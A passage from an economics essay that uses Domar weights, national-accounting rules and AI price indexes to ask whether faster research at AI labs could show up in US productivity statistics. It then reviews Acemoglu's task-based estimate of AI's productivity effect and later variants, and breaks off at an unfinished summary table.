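where e is about 2.718. At a weight of 0.5%, half a point of extra growth requires a gain of e¹, or 2.7-fold.

Multiplying the 0.1% weight by the logarithm of a 148-fold gain gives a 0.5% rise in GDP. Multiplying it by the percentage gain, 14,700%, would give 14.7%, which is absurd for a sector on which the country spends a thousandth of its income.

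The table below shows the gains that would be necessary in a single year, on top of the sector's usual progress.

| Weight | Matches roughly | Gain for an extra 0.5 points | Gain for an extra 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Research payroll, or one lab's research | 148-fold | 22,000-fold |
| 0.35% | Training compute in 2025 | 4.2-fold | 17-fold |
| 0.5% | AI services in 2025 | 2.7-fold | 7.4-fold |
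| 0.8% | All AI value added in 2025 | 1.9-fold | 3.5-fold |

The required gain is very sensitive to the weight, because the weight is in the exponent. Raising the weight eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.8%, reduces the required gain from 148-fold to less than a doubling. If the weight is based only on the 2025 sales of OpenAI and Anthropic, the gain would have to be about 6,000-fold. Any claim that the labs' progress could or could not show up in GDP therefore depends heavily on the choice of weight, and the estimates above differ by more than a factor of eight.

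A large efficiency gain can add little to GDP growth when the firm's sales are a small share of GDP. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with the previous version, through a lower price and greater efficiency, Tom's Hardware reports. If Anthropic had done this for everything it sells, and the whole reduction was a real efficiency gain, its efficiency would have risen 1.67-fold. Its third-quarter sales were 0.21% of GDP at an annual rate, so this would have added about 0.1 points to national growth, once.

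Choosing a weight is harder when it changes quickly within the year. Statisticians usually average the weights at the start and end of the period. Training compute was about 0.15% of GDP in 2024 and 0.35% in 2025, which averages 0.25%. At that weight, an extra half point of growth requires a 7.4-fold gain, compared with 4.2-fold at the 2025 weight. The 2025 weights therefore overstate how visible a speed-up during 2025 would have been, but they are closer to the right starting point for 2026.

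Constant spending shares are a reasonable assumption for the 1.9-fold gain and a doubtful one for the 148-fold gain.

### A one-off gain and a faster pace

Suppose AI tools let a lab get ten times as much research from each researcher and each chip. At the training-compute weight of 0.35%, national TFP rises by 0.35% × ln(10), or about 0.8 points. If research productivity stays at its new level the following year, output remains 0.8% higher, but the gain adds nothing further to growth.

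If the whole gain came in one year, it would pass the half-point mark, but only for that year, and TFP growth has differed by as much as 5 points from one year to another. Spread over five years, the gain would add 0.16 points a year, too little for anyone to detect. To add half a point a year for five years at this weight, the labs would need to gain 4.2-fold above trend each year, or more than 1,200-fold in total.

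A gain that affects only the researchers' own time would be even harder to see. If every AI researcher in the country became 12 times as productive, as the most enthusiastic Anthropic employees claimed to be, the one-time effect at a payroll weight of 0.1% would be about 0.25 percentage points.

The result is very different if "acceleration" means that AI itself improves faster, year after year, and that customers receive the improvement. AI models already become more efficient at a remarkable rate. Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two thirds each year, so that the same computing goes three times as far. Suppose that AI services improve at this rate too, and that a lab manages to fit ten years of such progress into one. Ten triplings multiply to a gain of about 59,000-fold. The usual progress would have produced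 one tripling anyway, so the extra is nine triplings, and at the services weight of 0.5% the extra growth is:

0.5% × 9 × ln(3) = about 5 percentage points

That increase would be easy to see, since it is larger than the 3.9% rise in 2021 and would come on top of ordinary growth. A sector that makes up half a percent of GDP can therefore visibly change the national figures if it improves fast enough. The labs' small share can explain why a doubling of research productivity would not show, but not how a decade of progress in a single year could stay hidden, if the progress reached customers and statisticians measured it.

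Between these cases, each extra year of progress the labs fit into a year adds ln(3), or about 1.1, times the weight to annual growth. To add half a point a year, progress would have to run at 1.9 times its usual pace at a weight of 0.5%, 2.3 times at 0.35%, and 5.6 times at 0.1%. These multiples are much smaller than the gains in the table because each extra year of progress is itself a tripling.

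METR estimates that Anthropic now makes two years' progress in one, which amounts to one extra tripling a year. With Anthropic's current weight of 0.21%, this formula gives an increase of about 0.23 points a year in national TFP growth. METR's full range of multiples gives 0.07 to 0.46 points. All of these are below the half-point threshold, so a real doubling of pace at Anthropic could easily go undetected. If every lab sped up as much, and all AI services made up 0.5% of GDP, the effect would be 0.55 points, just above the threshold.

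Both figures are probably too high, because a year of progress on test scores may be worth less to customers than a tripling of efficiency. For example, a model's better scores on hard mathematics don't help a firm that uses it to sort email.

Even without any acceleration, the formula implies that AI added about 0.6 points to TFP growth in 2025, if AI services become three times as efficient every year and customers get the full benefit. Korinek and McKelvey reach a higher upper bound of 4 points on real GDP growth in 2025, and 2 points in 2024, by assuming that the much faster quality-adjusted growth they find in AI output passes directly into final goods. Nothing in the official figures looks like that, and TFP growth fell in 2025. A 4-point contribution would be too large to be lost in the noise, though a 0.6-point one could be. Either most of the improvement isn't yet useful to customers,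 or the statistics don't record it.

### How fast the hidden range is shrinking

The weight is growing quickly. In Korinek and McKelvey's estimates, spending on AI computing grew by 145% in 2024 and 142% in 2025. GDP in current prices grows by about 5% a year, so the labs' share of it rises about 2.3-fold each year. At the 2024 weight of training compute, 0.15%, an extra half a percentage point of GDP growth would have required a 28-fold gain in a single year. At the 2025 weight, it would have required a 4.2-fold gain. If the weight grows at the same rate again, it will reach 0.8% in 2026 and 1.9% in 2027, and the required gain will fall to 1.9-fold and then 1.3-fold.

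The sales of OpenAI and Anthropic have grown even faster. The necessary gain was about 6,000-fold at their 2025 weight and about 4.5-fold at their weight in the third quarter of 2026. By the end of October, Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year, up from $71 billion a month earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). This "run rate" is recent sales scaled up to a year, not a full year's actual revenue. Adding the $50 billion a year that OpenAI reported to investors in September would put the two labs at 0.4% of GDP, and a 3.5-fold gain would then be enough.

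Growth at this pace can't last long. Another three years of it from 2025 would take training compute to 4.3% of GDP in 2028, or about $1.5 trillion. That one year of spending would exceed the $895 billion that Anthropic has committed, nearly all of it for computing, under contracts that run as late as 2036. There are already some signs of a slowdown. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its third-quarter revenue, although higher usage more than made up for them. The weight depends on what customers pay, so falling prices hold it down even when customers get more for their money.

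Even so, 47% a quarter is more than a fourfold rise over a year, and the labs have committed money on the assumption that growth will continue. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, about 0.2% of GDP, fall due within 12 months. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. Companies often miss such forecasts, but if OpenAI met this one and Anthropic's sales stayed at their October rate, the two labs' combined sales would be about 0.55% of GDP in 2027, and a 2.5-fold gain above trend would add half a percent to GDP.

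As the weight of AI services rises, even steady progress also adds more to TFP growth. If AI services tripled in efficiency every year, with full pass-through to customers and perfect measurement, they would have contributed about 0.25 points to TFP growth in 2024 and 0.6 points in 2025. If their weight grew another 2.3-fold, they would contribute about 1.3 points in 2026. National productivity growth would speed up noticeably even though research inside the labs went no faster. An economist who saw such a rise would need to know how much the weight had grown before attributing any of it to faster research.

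## How the national accounts record research done inside a lab

Statisticians measure what a lab spends, although the gains calculated so far assume that they can measure what it discovers. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) counts a company's research as investment even if the company never sells it, and values the research at cost. Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, dates this treatment to 1998 for software and 2013 for research and development (R&D). Before these changes, statisticians treated a company's own research as an expense, like its electricity, so it added nothing to GDP directly.

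### Following a dollar of research spending

Suppose a lab spends a dollar on research, paying researchers 25 cents and a cloud company 75 cents to rent chips. The lab keeps the results, so statisticians have no sale to count. They treat the research as if the lab had sold it to itself for what it cost. The lab's output rises by $1, and its value added rises by 25 cents because it bought 75 cents of computing. The cloud company pays 10 cents for electricity, so its value added is 65 cents, and the power company's is 10 cents. The three amounts sum to $1, which appears in GDP as business investment.

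When statisticians value a lab's R&D, they count pay, materials and, if the lab owns its chips, an estimate of what a year's use of them is worth. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* that the value of R&D therefore includes the computing that trains AI models. They estimate that software accounted for 45% of US business R&D in 2022.

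The R&D figures come from surveys in which companies report what they spent. BEA values software that companies write for themselves by adding up estimated costs, and it plans to do the same for data. In the method Santiago Calderón describes for data, statisticians estimate how many people work in each occupation, what they earn, and how much of their time goes into building databases (60% for database administrators, for example). They then scale up the pay to cover other costs, using the ratio of total output to pay in two industries, data processing and computer programming services. With a ratio of 2, each dollar of pay would count as $2 of investment. That ratio would badly understate the spending of an AI lab whose computing bill is several times its payroll. The R&D surveys avoid this problem if the lab reports its training runs as R&D.

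Statisticians value new films, books and music by their expected income rather than their cost. According to BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021), they estimate what the works will earn in future, after selling costs, and discount it at 7% a year. If a studio learned to make films twice as popular on the same budget, measured investment would therefore rise. It would not rise if a lab learned to train models twice as useful on the same budget, because the lab's research is valued at cost.

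AI models, like films, are expensive to make and cheap to copy. But a better model may replace a frontier model within months, and OpenAI spent far more in 2025 than it earned. Valuing models by their expected net income could therefore give a lower figure than valuing them at cost, and the figure would certainly be less stable.

### Taking inflation out of research

Statisticians also need a deflator for research spending, but nobody sells the research, so there is no price to track. They can instead use an index of what researchers, computing and other inputs cost. Dividing spending by that index makes measured output grow at the same rate as inputs, so measured productivity growth is zero by construction.

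To avoid this, BEA subtracts an allowance for productivity. In the method that Santiago Calderón sets out for data:

growth in the price index = growth in input costs − average TFP growth in two industries over the past five years

If wages and other input costs rise 4% and TFP in data processing and computer programming services has grown 2% a year, the price index rises 2%. A company that spends 4% more is then recorded as having 2% more real output.

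This method is experimental and applies only to data, but the official price index for software has similar ingredients, mainly the prices of packaged software and the wages of programmers, with an adjustment for productivity. The index moves slowly. In FRED's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, the index for software that companies write for themselves was 109.5 in 1985, 95.9 in 2019 and 89.8 in 2023. It fell by 1.6% a year from 2019 to 2023, and by less than a fifth over the full 38 years.

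Most of the growth in this kind of real investment therefore comes from higher spending. Companies spent $97.4 billion on writing their own software in 2024, 4.7% more than in 2023, according to FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*. Real investment grew 5.4%, according to the official growth rates republished on DBnomics. The price index therefore contributed only 0.7 points, in a year when programmers were rapidly taking up AI tools.

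### A lab that doubles its discoveries

Suppose a lab spends $100 million on research in each of two years, its input costs do not change, and it makes twice as many useful discoveries in the second year. The table uses an assumed productivity allowance of 2%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $100 million | $100 million |
| Useful discoveries | 10 | 20 |
| Real research, with no productivity allowance | $100 million | $100 million |
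| Real research, with the allowance | $100 million | $102 million |
| Real research, if statisticians could count discoveries | $100 million | $200 million |

Statisticians would have recorded the same extra $2 million even if the lab had discovered nothing.

The lab's own gain could affect the allowance only through the TFP of the two industries, and only slightly. Suppose the lab produces 5% of their output and the doubling of its productivity is fully counted. TFP growth in the two industries would be about 3.5 points higher that year (5% × ln 2), which would raise the five-year average by 0.7 points. Recorded real research would then grow by 2.7% instead of 2%. Even this estimate is probably too high, because part of the lab's output is the research itself, which statisticians measure by its cost.

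Training compute was 0.35% of GDP in 2025. At that weight, a doubling of research productivity would add only about 0.24 percentage points to growth if statisticians could measure it, and a 4.2-fold gain would add half a point. Under the cost method, either gain would add almost nothing to recorded growth in the year it happened. A lab that doubles its budget and learns nothing new still doubles its recorded investment.

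If the discoveries lead to better models, the missing output may show up later in what customers pay for those models or produce with them. But statisticians will have underestimated the lab's stock of knowledge, because they added $102 million to it instead of $200 million. With too little capital on record, they will attribute more of the later growth to TFP, possibly in a different industry from the one that did the research.

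Changes in the accounting rules can also affect measured growth. International guidance asks countries to start counting companies' own databases as investment in 2029–30. Santiago Calderón estimates that this investment was worth $875 billion in the US in 2024, and that including it would have added 0.07 percentage points a year to measured GDP growth from 2002 to 2024. That equals the low end of the range calculated above for Anthropic's speed-up.

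### Sales to companies, free use and imported chips

Most of what the labs sell to other companies is an intermediate input, so it is not counted separately in GDP. Suppose a law firm that bills households $100 for contracts starts paying a lab $10 for a model that helps draft them. GDP stays at $100 unless the firm delivers more or better contracts, or its staff use the time they save to produce something else.

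If the model becomes twice as good at the same price, an ideal price index would double the lab's real output from $10 to $20. It would also double the law firm's real purchases from the lab, which lowers the firm's real value added by $10. The two changes cancel, so real GDP is the same whether or not statisticians adjust for the improvement. Mismeasuring the price of AI therefore distorts real GDP only where the AI service is a final product, such as a household subscription, an export or an investment.

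Whether the accounts record spending as a purchased input or an investment depends partly on the contract. In a preliminary draft, *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) separate the industries that produce AI and other software from those that use it. They argue that official figures are inaccurate because cloud services hide investment, price indexes miss improvements in quality, and a few frontier firms dominate the averages.

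A company might pay a cloud service by use to adapt a model to its own documents, then rely on the result for three years. Economically, this spending is an investment, but statisticians record it as a running cost, so GDP is too low by the amount spent. If the company had hired programmers to write the same tool, their work would have counted as investment.

Under international rules agreed in 2025, a software licence of a year or more now counts as an asset even if the software runs in the cloud, and so does a long-term lease of dedicated hardware if the customer bears the risk. The rules do not cover pay-per-use access, which is how companies buy much of their AI.

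Bontadini and colleagues would go further and treat even everyday use of a rented model as the use of capital owned by another company. This would change little for the economy as a whole, but it would move capital income from the industries that sell AI to those that use it, where researchers looking for signs that AI is spreading would expect to find it.

GDP also leaves out free use. When a household asks a free chatbot a question that costs the lab a cent of computing, the cloud company's value added rises by a cent and the lab's falls by a cent, so GDP doesn't change. If a household switches from a $20 monthly subscription to the free version, GDP falls by $20 a month, although the household may have lost very little. Korinek and McKelvey's compute-based method measures the amount of free use but not its benefit to users, which probably exceeds what the labs collect from them.

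Chips enter GDP as investment, but statisticians subtract the foreign-produced part as imports. Suppose a cloud company buys a chip for $30,000, of which $10,000 went to factories abroad and $20,000 to the American company that designed it. Investment rises by $30,000, imports by $10,000 and GDP by $20,000. If the whole price had gone abroad, buying the chip would have added nothing to GDP. The chip adds to GDP again when a lab rents it, because the rent becomes part of the cost of the lab's research.

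A mistake in chip prices can even make productivity look too high. Korinek and McKelvey cite research from 2018 showing that official figures substantially understated how fast semiconductor prices were falling. For an imported chip, the mistake raises or lowers real investment and real imports together, so it cancels out in GDP but not in the capital stock. If chips have improved more than the figures show, companies have more real computing power than statisticians think, and some of what looks like TFP growth actually comes from those chips.

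### Pricing AI at a fixed level of ability

Korinek and McKelvey tried to estimate how much real AI output the official figures miss by tracking the price of AI of the same quality over time. They sorted models into tiers by test scores and followed the price of the cheapest model in each tier on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. They waited a month after a new tier appeared before adding it to the index, so that the launch of a better model would not count as a jump in output.

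Prices at a fixed level of ability fell about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as much text as a year earlier. But models' answers to the same test questions also became about 2.2 times as long each year, and a customer who wants an answer gains nothing from the extra words. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives a 16-fold gain per dollar, equivalent to a 94% annual fall in price. Spending on inference rose about 2.4-fold a year, so real inference output rose about 39-fold a year.

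For training, they multiplied the growth in physical computing (about threefold a year) by the gain in algorithmic efficiency (also roughly threefold a year), which gave nearly ninefold annual growth. Combining training and inference, they found that real AI output grew 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025, or about 24-fold each year.

Their data show why such numbers should not be treated as value. They estimate that the AI sector's value added in 2025 was $31.2 trillion at 2023 prices, about as much as US GDP, but only $251 billion at 2025 prices. Customers use so much AI because it has become cheap, and they would not have bought $31 trillion of it at the old price. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with computer chips, where real output grew enormously while the industry's share of GDP stayed small and fairly stable.

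The upper bounds of 2 points of extra US growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025 assume that all of this improvement reaches final goods, which Korinek and McKelvey do not claim. They say that the way AI services turn into final output is poorly understood, that benchmark gains may not add economic value, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks.

Bontadini and colleagues also built a price index for AI, and theirs falls much more slowly. They took the launch prices of 21 leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026, starting with GPT-4, and averaged each model's prices for reading and writing a token, a chunk of text about three quarters of a word long. They left two unusual models out of the trend and gave less weight to six with especially high launch prices. On this trend, prices fell 24.5% a year. When they divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch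 Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, the decline rose to 38.5% a year.

| Price index | What it follows | Change per year | What a dollar buys a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEA | Software that companies write for themselves, 2019–23 | −1.6% | 1.02 times as much |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Text from leading models | −24.5% | 1.3 times |
| Bontadini and colleagues | The same, adjusted for test scores | −38.5% | 1.6 times |
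| Korinek and McKelvey | Computing needed to train a model of fixed ability | about −65% | about 3 times |
| Korinek and McKelvey | The cheapest model at each level of ability | −94% | 16 times |

The two estimates for AI services, 1.6 times and 16 times, differ because they describe different customers. A company that uses AI to sort its email can switch to the cheapest model that does the job, so its costs fall about as fast as the last row indicates. A programmer who always wants the newest model pays closer to the launch price each time and gains mainly from better work.

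Both methods have weak points. The 38.5% figure comes from only 19 observations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 56%. It also treats a model that scores 150 as worth about 15% more than one that scores 130, although the scale has no natural zero and customers may value the difference much more or much less. The 94% figure relies on test scores to decide which models are equally good, and a cheap model that matches an expensive one on tests may be worse at real work. Both estimates support the conclusion that AI prices fall far faster than the official software index, though no one knows how much faster.

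### Software's share of productivity growth

The official figures already show a large effect from software, which suggests they could also show one from AI. Bontadini and colleagues calculate that software contributed about 1.0 percentage point of the 2.0% annual growth in US labour productivity from 2017 to 2024. It also accounted for about half of the increase in growth since 2012–17, when productivity rose 0.8% a year.

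This figure is the sum of two effects. TFP gains in the industries that produce software contributed 0.37 points a year, and growth in the software available to workers across the economy contributed 0.67 points. The producing industries make up only about 6% of the nonfarm business economy but account for more than 40% of the pickup in TFP growth. A small part of the economy can therefore make a visible difference to national productivity, even though its output is hard to measure.

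That is good evidence against the view that nothing shows up in the statistics, but it is evidence about software. The paper uses software as a proxy for AI and leaves to further research how much of the pickup AI caused. Most software still has little to do with generative AI. The 2026 draft estimates that traditional products made up 83% of the $1.24 trillion world software market in 2025, and the period studied begins five years before ChatGPT's release.

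The method also doesn't test whether software caused the growth attributed to it. It multiplies the growth in software capital by software's share of income, assuming that companies pay for software what it adds to output. If companies bought software that didn't help them, the method would credit the software with growth that came from something else. This is one reason the result can be consistent with Luck's finding that industries more exposed to AI did not speed up more than others.

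An industry's contribution to productivity growth also depends on its size. Bontadini and colleagues compare software with steam power, which had a Domar weight of 0.2% in Britain between 1760 and 1800, almost exactly Anthropic's weight in late 2026. The steam industry's productivity grew about 3% a year, but steam added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to labour productivity. From 1830 to 1860, when its weight had reached 3.4%, it added 0.29 points a year.

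The draft also illustrates how a few firms can dominate the averages. When Bontadini and colleagues separated the industries that produce software from the rest of the US economy, they found that much of the recent rise in the share of income going to software and other digital capital had taken place in those industries. The share rose only modestly elsewhere. Counting companies' cloud payments as rent on capital narrowed the gap, so AI and other digital tools may have spread further than the official figures suggest. But the cloud data do not separate AI from ordinary storage and computing, so the adjustment can't show how much of the spread is AI.

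### Whether the missing output is large enough to matter

Economists had a similar argument about the internet. US productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s, just as people began to spend hours a day on free digital services, and some economists suspected that GDP was missing the benefits. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf examined this idea in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), as did Chad Syverson in 2017. According to Korinek and McKelvey, both studies concluded that the errors were real but were too small to explain the slowdown and did not match its pattern across countries.

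A measurement error can explain a slowdown in productivity growth only if the error grows. If statisticians miss half a point of growth every year, measured growth is half a point too low both before and after the slowdown. If unmeasured digital output were the cause, productivity growth should also have slowed most in the countries where people and companies used digital technology most.

The sceptics' case also looks strong for AI today. A wrong price index directly distorts GDP only for the part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales that goes to households and foreign customers. If that part is a third, which is a guess, it amounts to about 0.1% of GDP. If statisticians recorded no fall in price when the true fall was 38.5% a year, they would miss about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. With a true fall of 94%, they would miss about 0.3 points, which is still less than the half-point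 that would stand out. The main uncertainty is about output that never appears as a sale, such as free use and the better work that companies do with AI.

Korinek and McKelvey accept the sceptics' conclusion about the past and do not claim that errors in measuring AI materially affect headline figures now. Their argument is about the future. Chips and the internet made people more productive, so the gains depended on human time and attention, which limited the size of both the gains and the errors. AI may be able to replace human labour in a growing range of work, and a technology that doesn't need a person at every step doesn't have this limit.

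Replacing people could make the errors larger. Suppose households pay human translators $100 a year, then switch to an AI service that does equally good work for $1. If statisticians treat the two as the same service, they record a 99% fall in its price and no change in real output, and the translators can produce something else. If they treat the AI service as a new product, they record the drop in spending as a 99% fall in real output. That error is far larger than missing a year's improvement in a chatbot. Something similar happened when the official price index for telecommunications was slow to include mobile phones. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated that the index rose about 2.3 points a year too fast as a result.

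Whether AI will replace labour on this scale is a separate question, but the available estimates suggest that earlier software did not. Bontadini and colleagues estimated how companies in nine industries and 12 countries responded to changes in software prices between 1998 and 2019. They found an elasticity of substitution between software and all other inputs of 0.39. This elasticity measures how readily companies shift from one to the other when relative prices change. A value below one means the two are complements, so companies that paid less for software spent a smaller share of their budgets on it. But the data end almost three years before ChatGPT's release and cover the kind of software that Korinek and McKelvey already accept was a complement to labour.

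## Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity

If AI adds much to productivity, most of the gain will come from the businesses that use the models, not from the labs that make them. The best-known forecast of that gain, by the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, also relies on Hulten's theorem. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Several later forecasters have kept his formula and changed the numbers in it.

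### From industries to tasks

Acemoglu replaced the industries in Hulten's formula with tasks, such as drafting a contract or answering a customer's complaint. In his model, workers or machines carry out each task, and all the tasks together produce the country's output. If AI lowers the cost of a task, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the percentage saving times the task's share of GDP. For example, if drafting contracts makes up 2% of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 10%, the country gets the same contracts and saves 0.2% of GDP, so TFP rises by 0.2%.

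Adding up all the tasks gives:

TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks that AI affects × average cost saving in those tasks

The task shares sum to one, unlike Domar weights, because tasks in the model do not use each other's output as intermediate inputs. Acemoglu measures savings against the cost of labour and capital alone, so the savings and the weights have the same basis.

AI can lower the cost of a task by taking it over completely, which Acemoglu calls automation. It can also do part of the work or give the worker better information, which he calls task complementarity. The formula treats the two alike because both make the same work cost less.

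### Where the inputs come from

Acemoglu took his inputs from other researchers' work:

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Labour tasks that AI could largely do | 20% | GPT-4's ratings of tasks, weighted by wages |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to hand to AI | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | The average of two experiments |
| Labour's share of total costs | 53.5% | US industry accounts |

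The first figure comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 to rate 19,265 tasks in a US government database of occupations. Each rating was the share of the task that AI and the software built on it could do, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. Acemoglu counted tasks rated above 50% as exposed to AI, grouped them by occupation and weighted each occupation by its share of wages. His cut-off ignores a task that AI could half do and counts in full one that it could three-quarters do, so it understates exposure for some tasks and overstates it for others.

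The 23% is the weakest input. It comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated that computer vision, software that interprets images, would save more than it cost in 23% of the tasks exposed to it. Acemoglu applied the figure to every exposed task, including those that suit language models, because he had no equivalent estimate for them. He acknowledged that this was a significant step. Multiplying 20% by 23% gives his estimate that AI will affect tasks making up 4.6% of GDP within ten years.

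He also describes the 23% as the share that firms could profitably automate within ten years. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) describes it as the share that would be profitable at current costs. Using it for a whole decade therefore assumes that AI will not get cheaper.

Acemoglu estimated the saving in labour costs by averaging the results of two experiments. Noy and Zhang found that professionals wrote press releases and short reports about 40% faster with ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer service staff resolved problems about 14% faster with an AI assistant. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, in which programmers using GitHub Copilot completed a coding job 55.8% faster, because few other jobs suit an AI tool so well. Including it would raise the average saving to 36% and the final estimate to 0.89%.

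Labour is only part of the cost of a task. If a task costs $100, of which $53.50 is labour, saving 27% of the labour saves about $14.40, or 14.4% of the total cost. The full calculation is:

20% × 23% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years

A draft from April 2024 gave a ceiling of 0.71%, which also appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and some later articles. This differs from the final version's figure because the draft used a labour share of 57%.

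### Hard tasks

Acemoglu thought that even 0.66% was probably too high, because the experiments tested work that AI learns easily. He defines an easy-to-learn task as one with a reliable measure of success and a simple link between actions and results. Boiling an egg is easy in this sense, and so is writing standard code, which either works or doesn't. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard because there are many possible causes and no large collection of confirmed diagnoses to learn from. A model that learns from doctors' decisions instead will tend to perform like an average doctor.

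To separate easy tasks from hard ones, Acemoglu and a research assistant labelled 500 exposed tasks by hand, then trained a model to label all 4,089 from the wording of their descriptions. Weighted by wages, about 73% of the exposed work was easy. For hard tasks he assumed a labour saving of 7%, half the customer service result, which is 3.7% of total cost. Easy tasks then make up 3.3% of GDP and hard ones 1.3%:

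3.3% × 14.4% + 1.3% × 3.7% = 0.53%

(The rounded figures give 0.52%.) The 7% is a guess, as Acemoglu says, but it has little effect on the result. If AI saved nothing in hard tasks, the total would still be about 0.48%.

### From TFP to GDP

GDP should rise by more than TFP, because a more productive economy also builds up more capital. Suppose capital grows as fast as GDP, and capital's share of income is 43%:

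GDP growth = TFP growth + 0.43 × GDP growth

Solving for GDP growth gives TFP growth ÷ 0.57, or about 1.75 times TFP growth. A TFP gain of 0.66% becomes a GDP gain of 1.16%, and 0.53% becomes 0.93%. Acemoglu also used a fuller model, in which automation leads firms to use more capital relative to output, and got a GDP gain of 1.4% to 1.56%. He points out that the extra GDP in this version doesn't make households better off, because they consume less to pay for the investment.

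With hours worked unchanged, a 1.16% rise in GDP is also a 1.16% rise in labour productivity, or about 0.12 percentage points a year. This is the figure to compare with forecasts of labour productivity, which are usually higher than forecasts of TFP for the same technology.

### How much the inputs matter

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, modest disagreements about each one can lead to very different totals. If the exposed share, the profitable share and the total cost saving were all twice as high, the result would be eight times as high:

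40% × 46% × 28.8% = 5.3% over ten years

Doubling all three inputs raises the estimate to about half a percentage point a year, roughly the smallest change in national productivity growth that would stand out. None of the doubled inputs looks impossible. Halving all three would reduce the estimate to 0.08% over ten years. Acemoglu's own forecast of about 0.07 points a year is far too small to detect, so flat productivity figures can't confirm or refute it.

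Surveys of AI use at work suggest that Acemoglu's 4.6% may already be too low. In those cited by The Economist, 5.7% of US working hours involved generative AI by mid-2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because using AI doesn't necessarily save money. But if the share of work that AI profitably affects is already near 4.6%, it is unlikely to stay there until the mid-2030s.

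### The same formula with different inputs

Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula and got 0.68 points of TFP growth a year, ten times his estimate. They put the exposed share at 60% (three times Acemoglu's figure), the profitable share at 50% (2.2 times), the labour saving at 40% (1.5 times) and the labour share at 57%. The lowest and highest values they found in the literature give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

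The 60% comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated exposure by the abilities jobs need instead of the tasks they involve. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that it is not a share of GDP, but assume the two are similar. A broader definition of exposure also includes work that AI probably helps less, so combining it with savings measured on writing, programming and customer service probably overstates the gain.

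Their figure for profitable tasks is easier to defend. It assumes that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which would make AI worthwhile for about half of exposed vision tasks within ten years. Acemoglu knew of this estimate but did not use it because automating a task also involves programming and data costs. He did test a 10% annual fall in total costs, which he considered quite aggressive. That raised the profitable share to 30% and the TFP gain to about 0.9%.

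*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) has a much higher estimate, 19.9% over ten years. It uses new experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which people with AI were 1.81 times as productive as people without it. The time that a task takes is assumed to fall by 8% a year as models improve, so by the fifth year workers would be about 2.75 times as productive, a gain of 175%. The calculation is:

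19.9% × 175% × 57% = 19.9%

The calculation gives a much larger result than Acemoglu's partly because it leaves out the profitable share, and so assumes that firms will use AI for every exposed task. The other main reason is that it multiplies by the percentage gain in productivity instead of the saving in labour. Someone who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36% of the time to do the same work, so the saving in labour is 64%, not 175%. Using 64% would reduce the total to about 7.2%, and also multiplying by Acemoglu's 23% profitable share would reduce it to about 1.7%. Calculating the gain with logarithms, as for the labs, gives 11.5% before multiplying by the 23%.

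OECD researchers applied the formula to individual industries, using forecasts of how fast firms will adopt AI. Their first paper, *Miracle or Myth*, estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) extended the work to the G7 countries and estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the most exposed countries, depending on whether adoption is slow, medium or fast. The latest version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 US industries and estimates that AI would add up to 0.9 points a year to TFP growth. The gains are largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest in manual work.

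For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic's economists sampled 100,000 real conversations and asked Claude to estimate how long each task would take with and without its help. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that its help cut the time by about 80%. The economists concluded that current models could raise annual US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points over the next decade.

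Putting an 80% saving into Acemoglu's formula gives a labour productivity gain of about 0.35 points a year. If firms also use AI for every exposed task, the gain is about 1.5 points, which is close to Anthropic's figure. The assumption about how widely firms use AI therefore matters more here than the saving per task.

The 80% is probably too high for the average exposed task. People tend to bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, and Claude estimated its own usefulness. Anthropic also acknowledges that the estimate leaves out time people spend on the task outside the conversation, such as checking the answer. The company later cut its productivity forecast by about half to allow for failed tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. When businesses used Claude through its programming interface, it succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would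 take a person under an hour and about 45% of those that would take over five hours.

The results are:

| Estimate | Main difference from Acemoglu | Points a year | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
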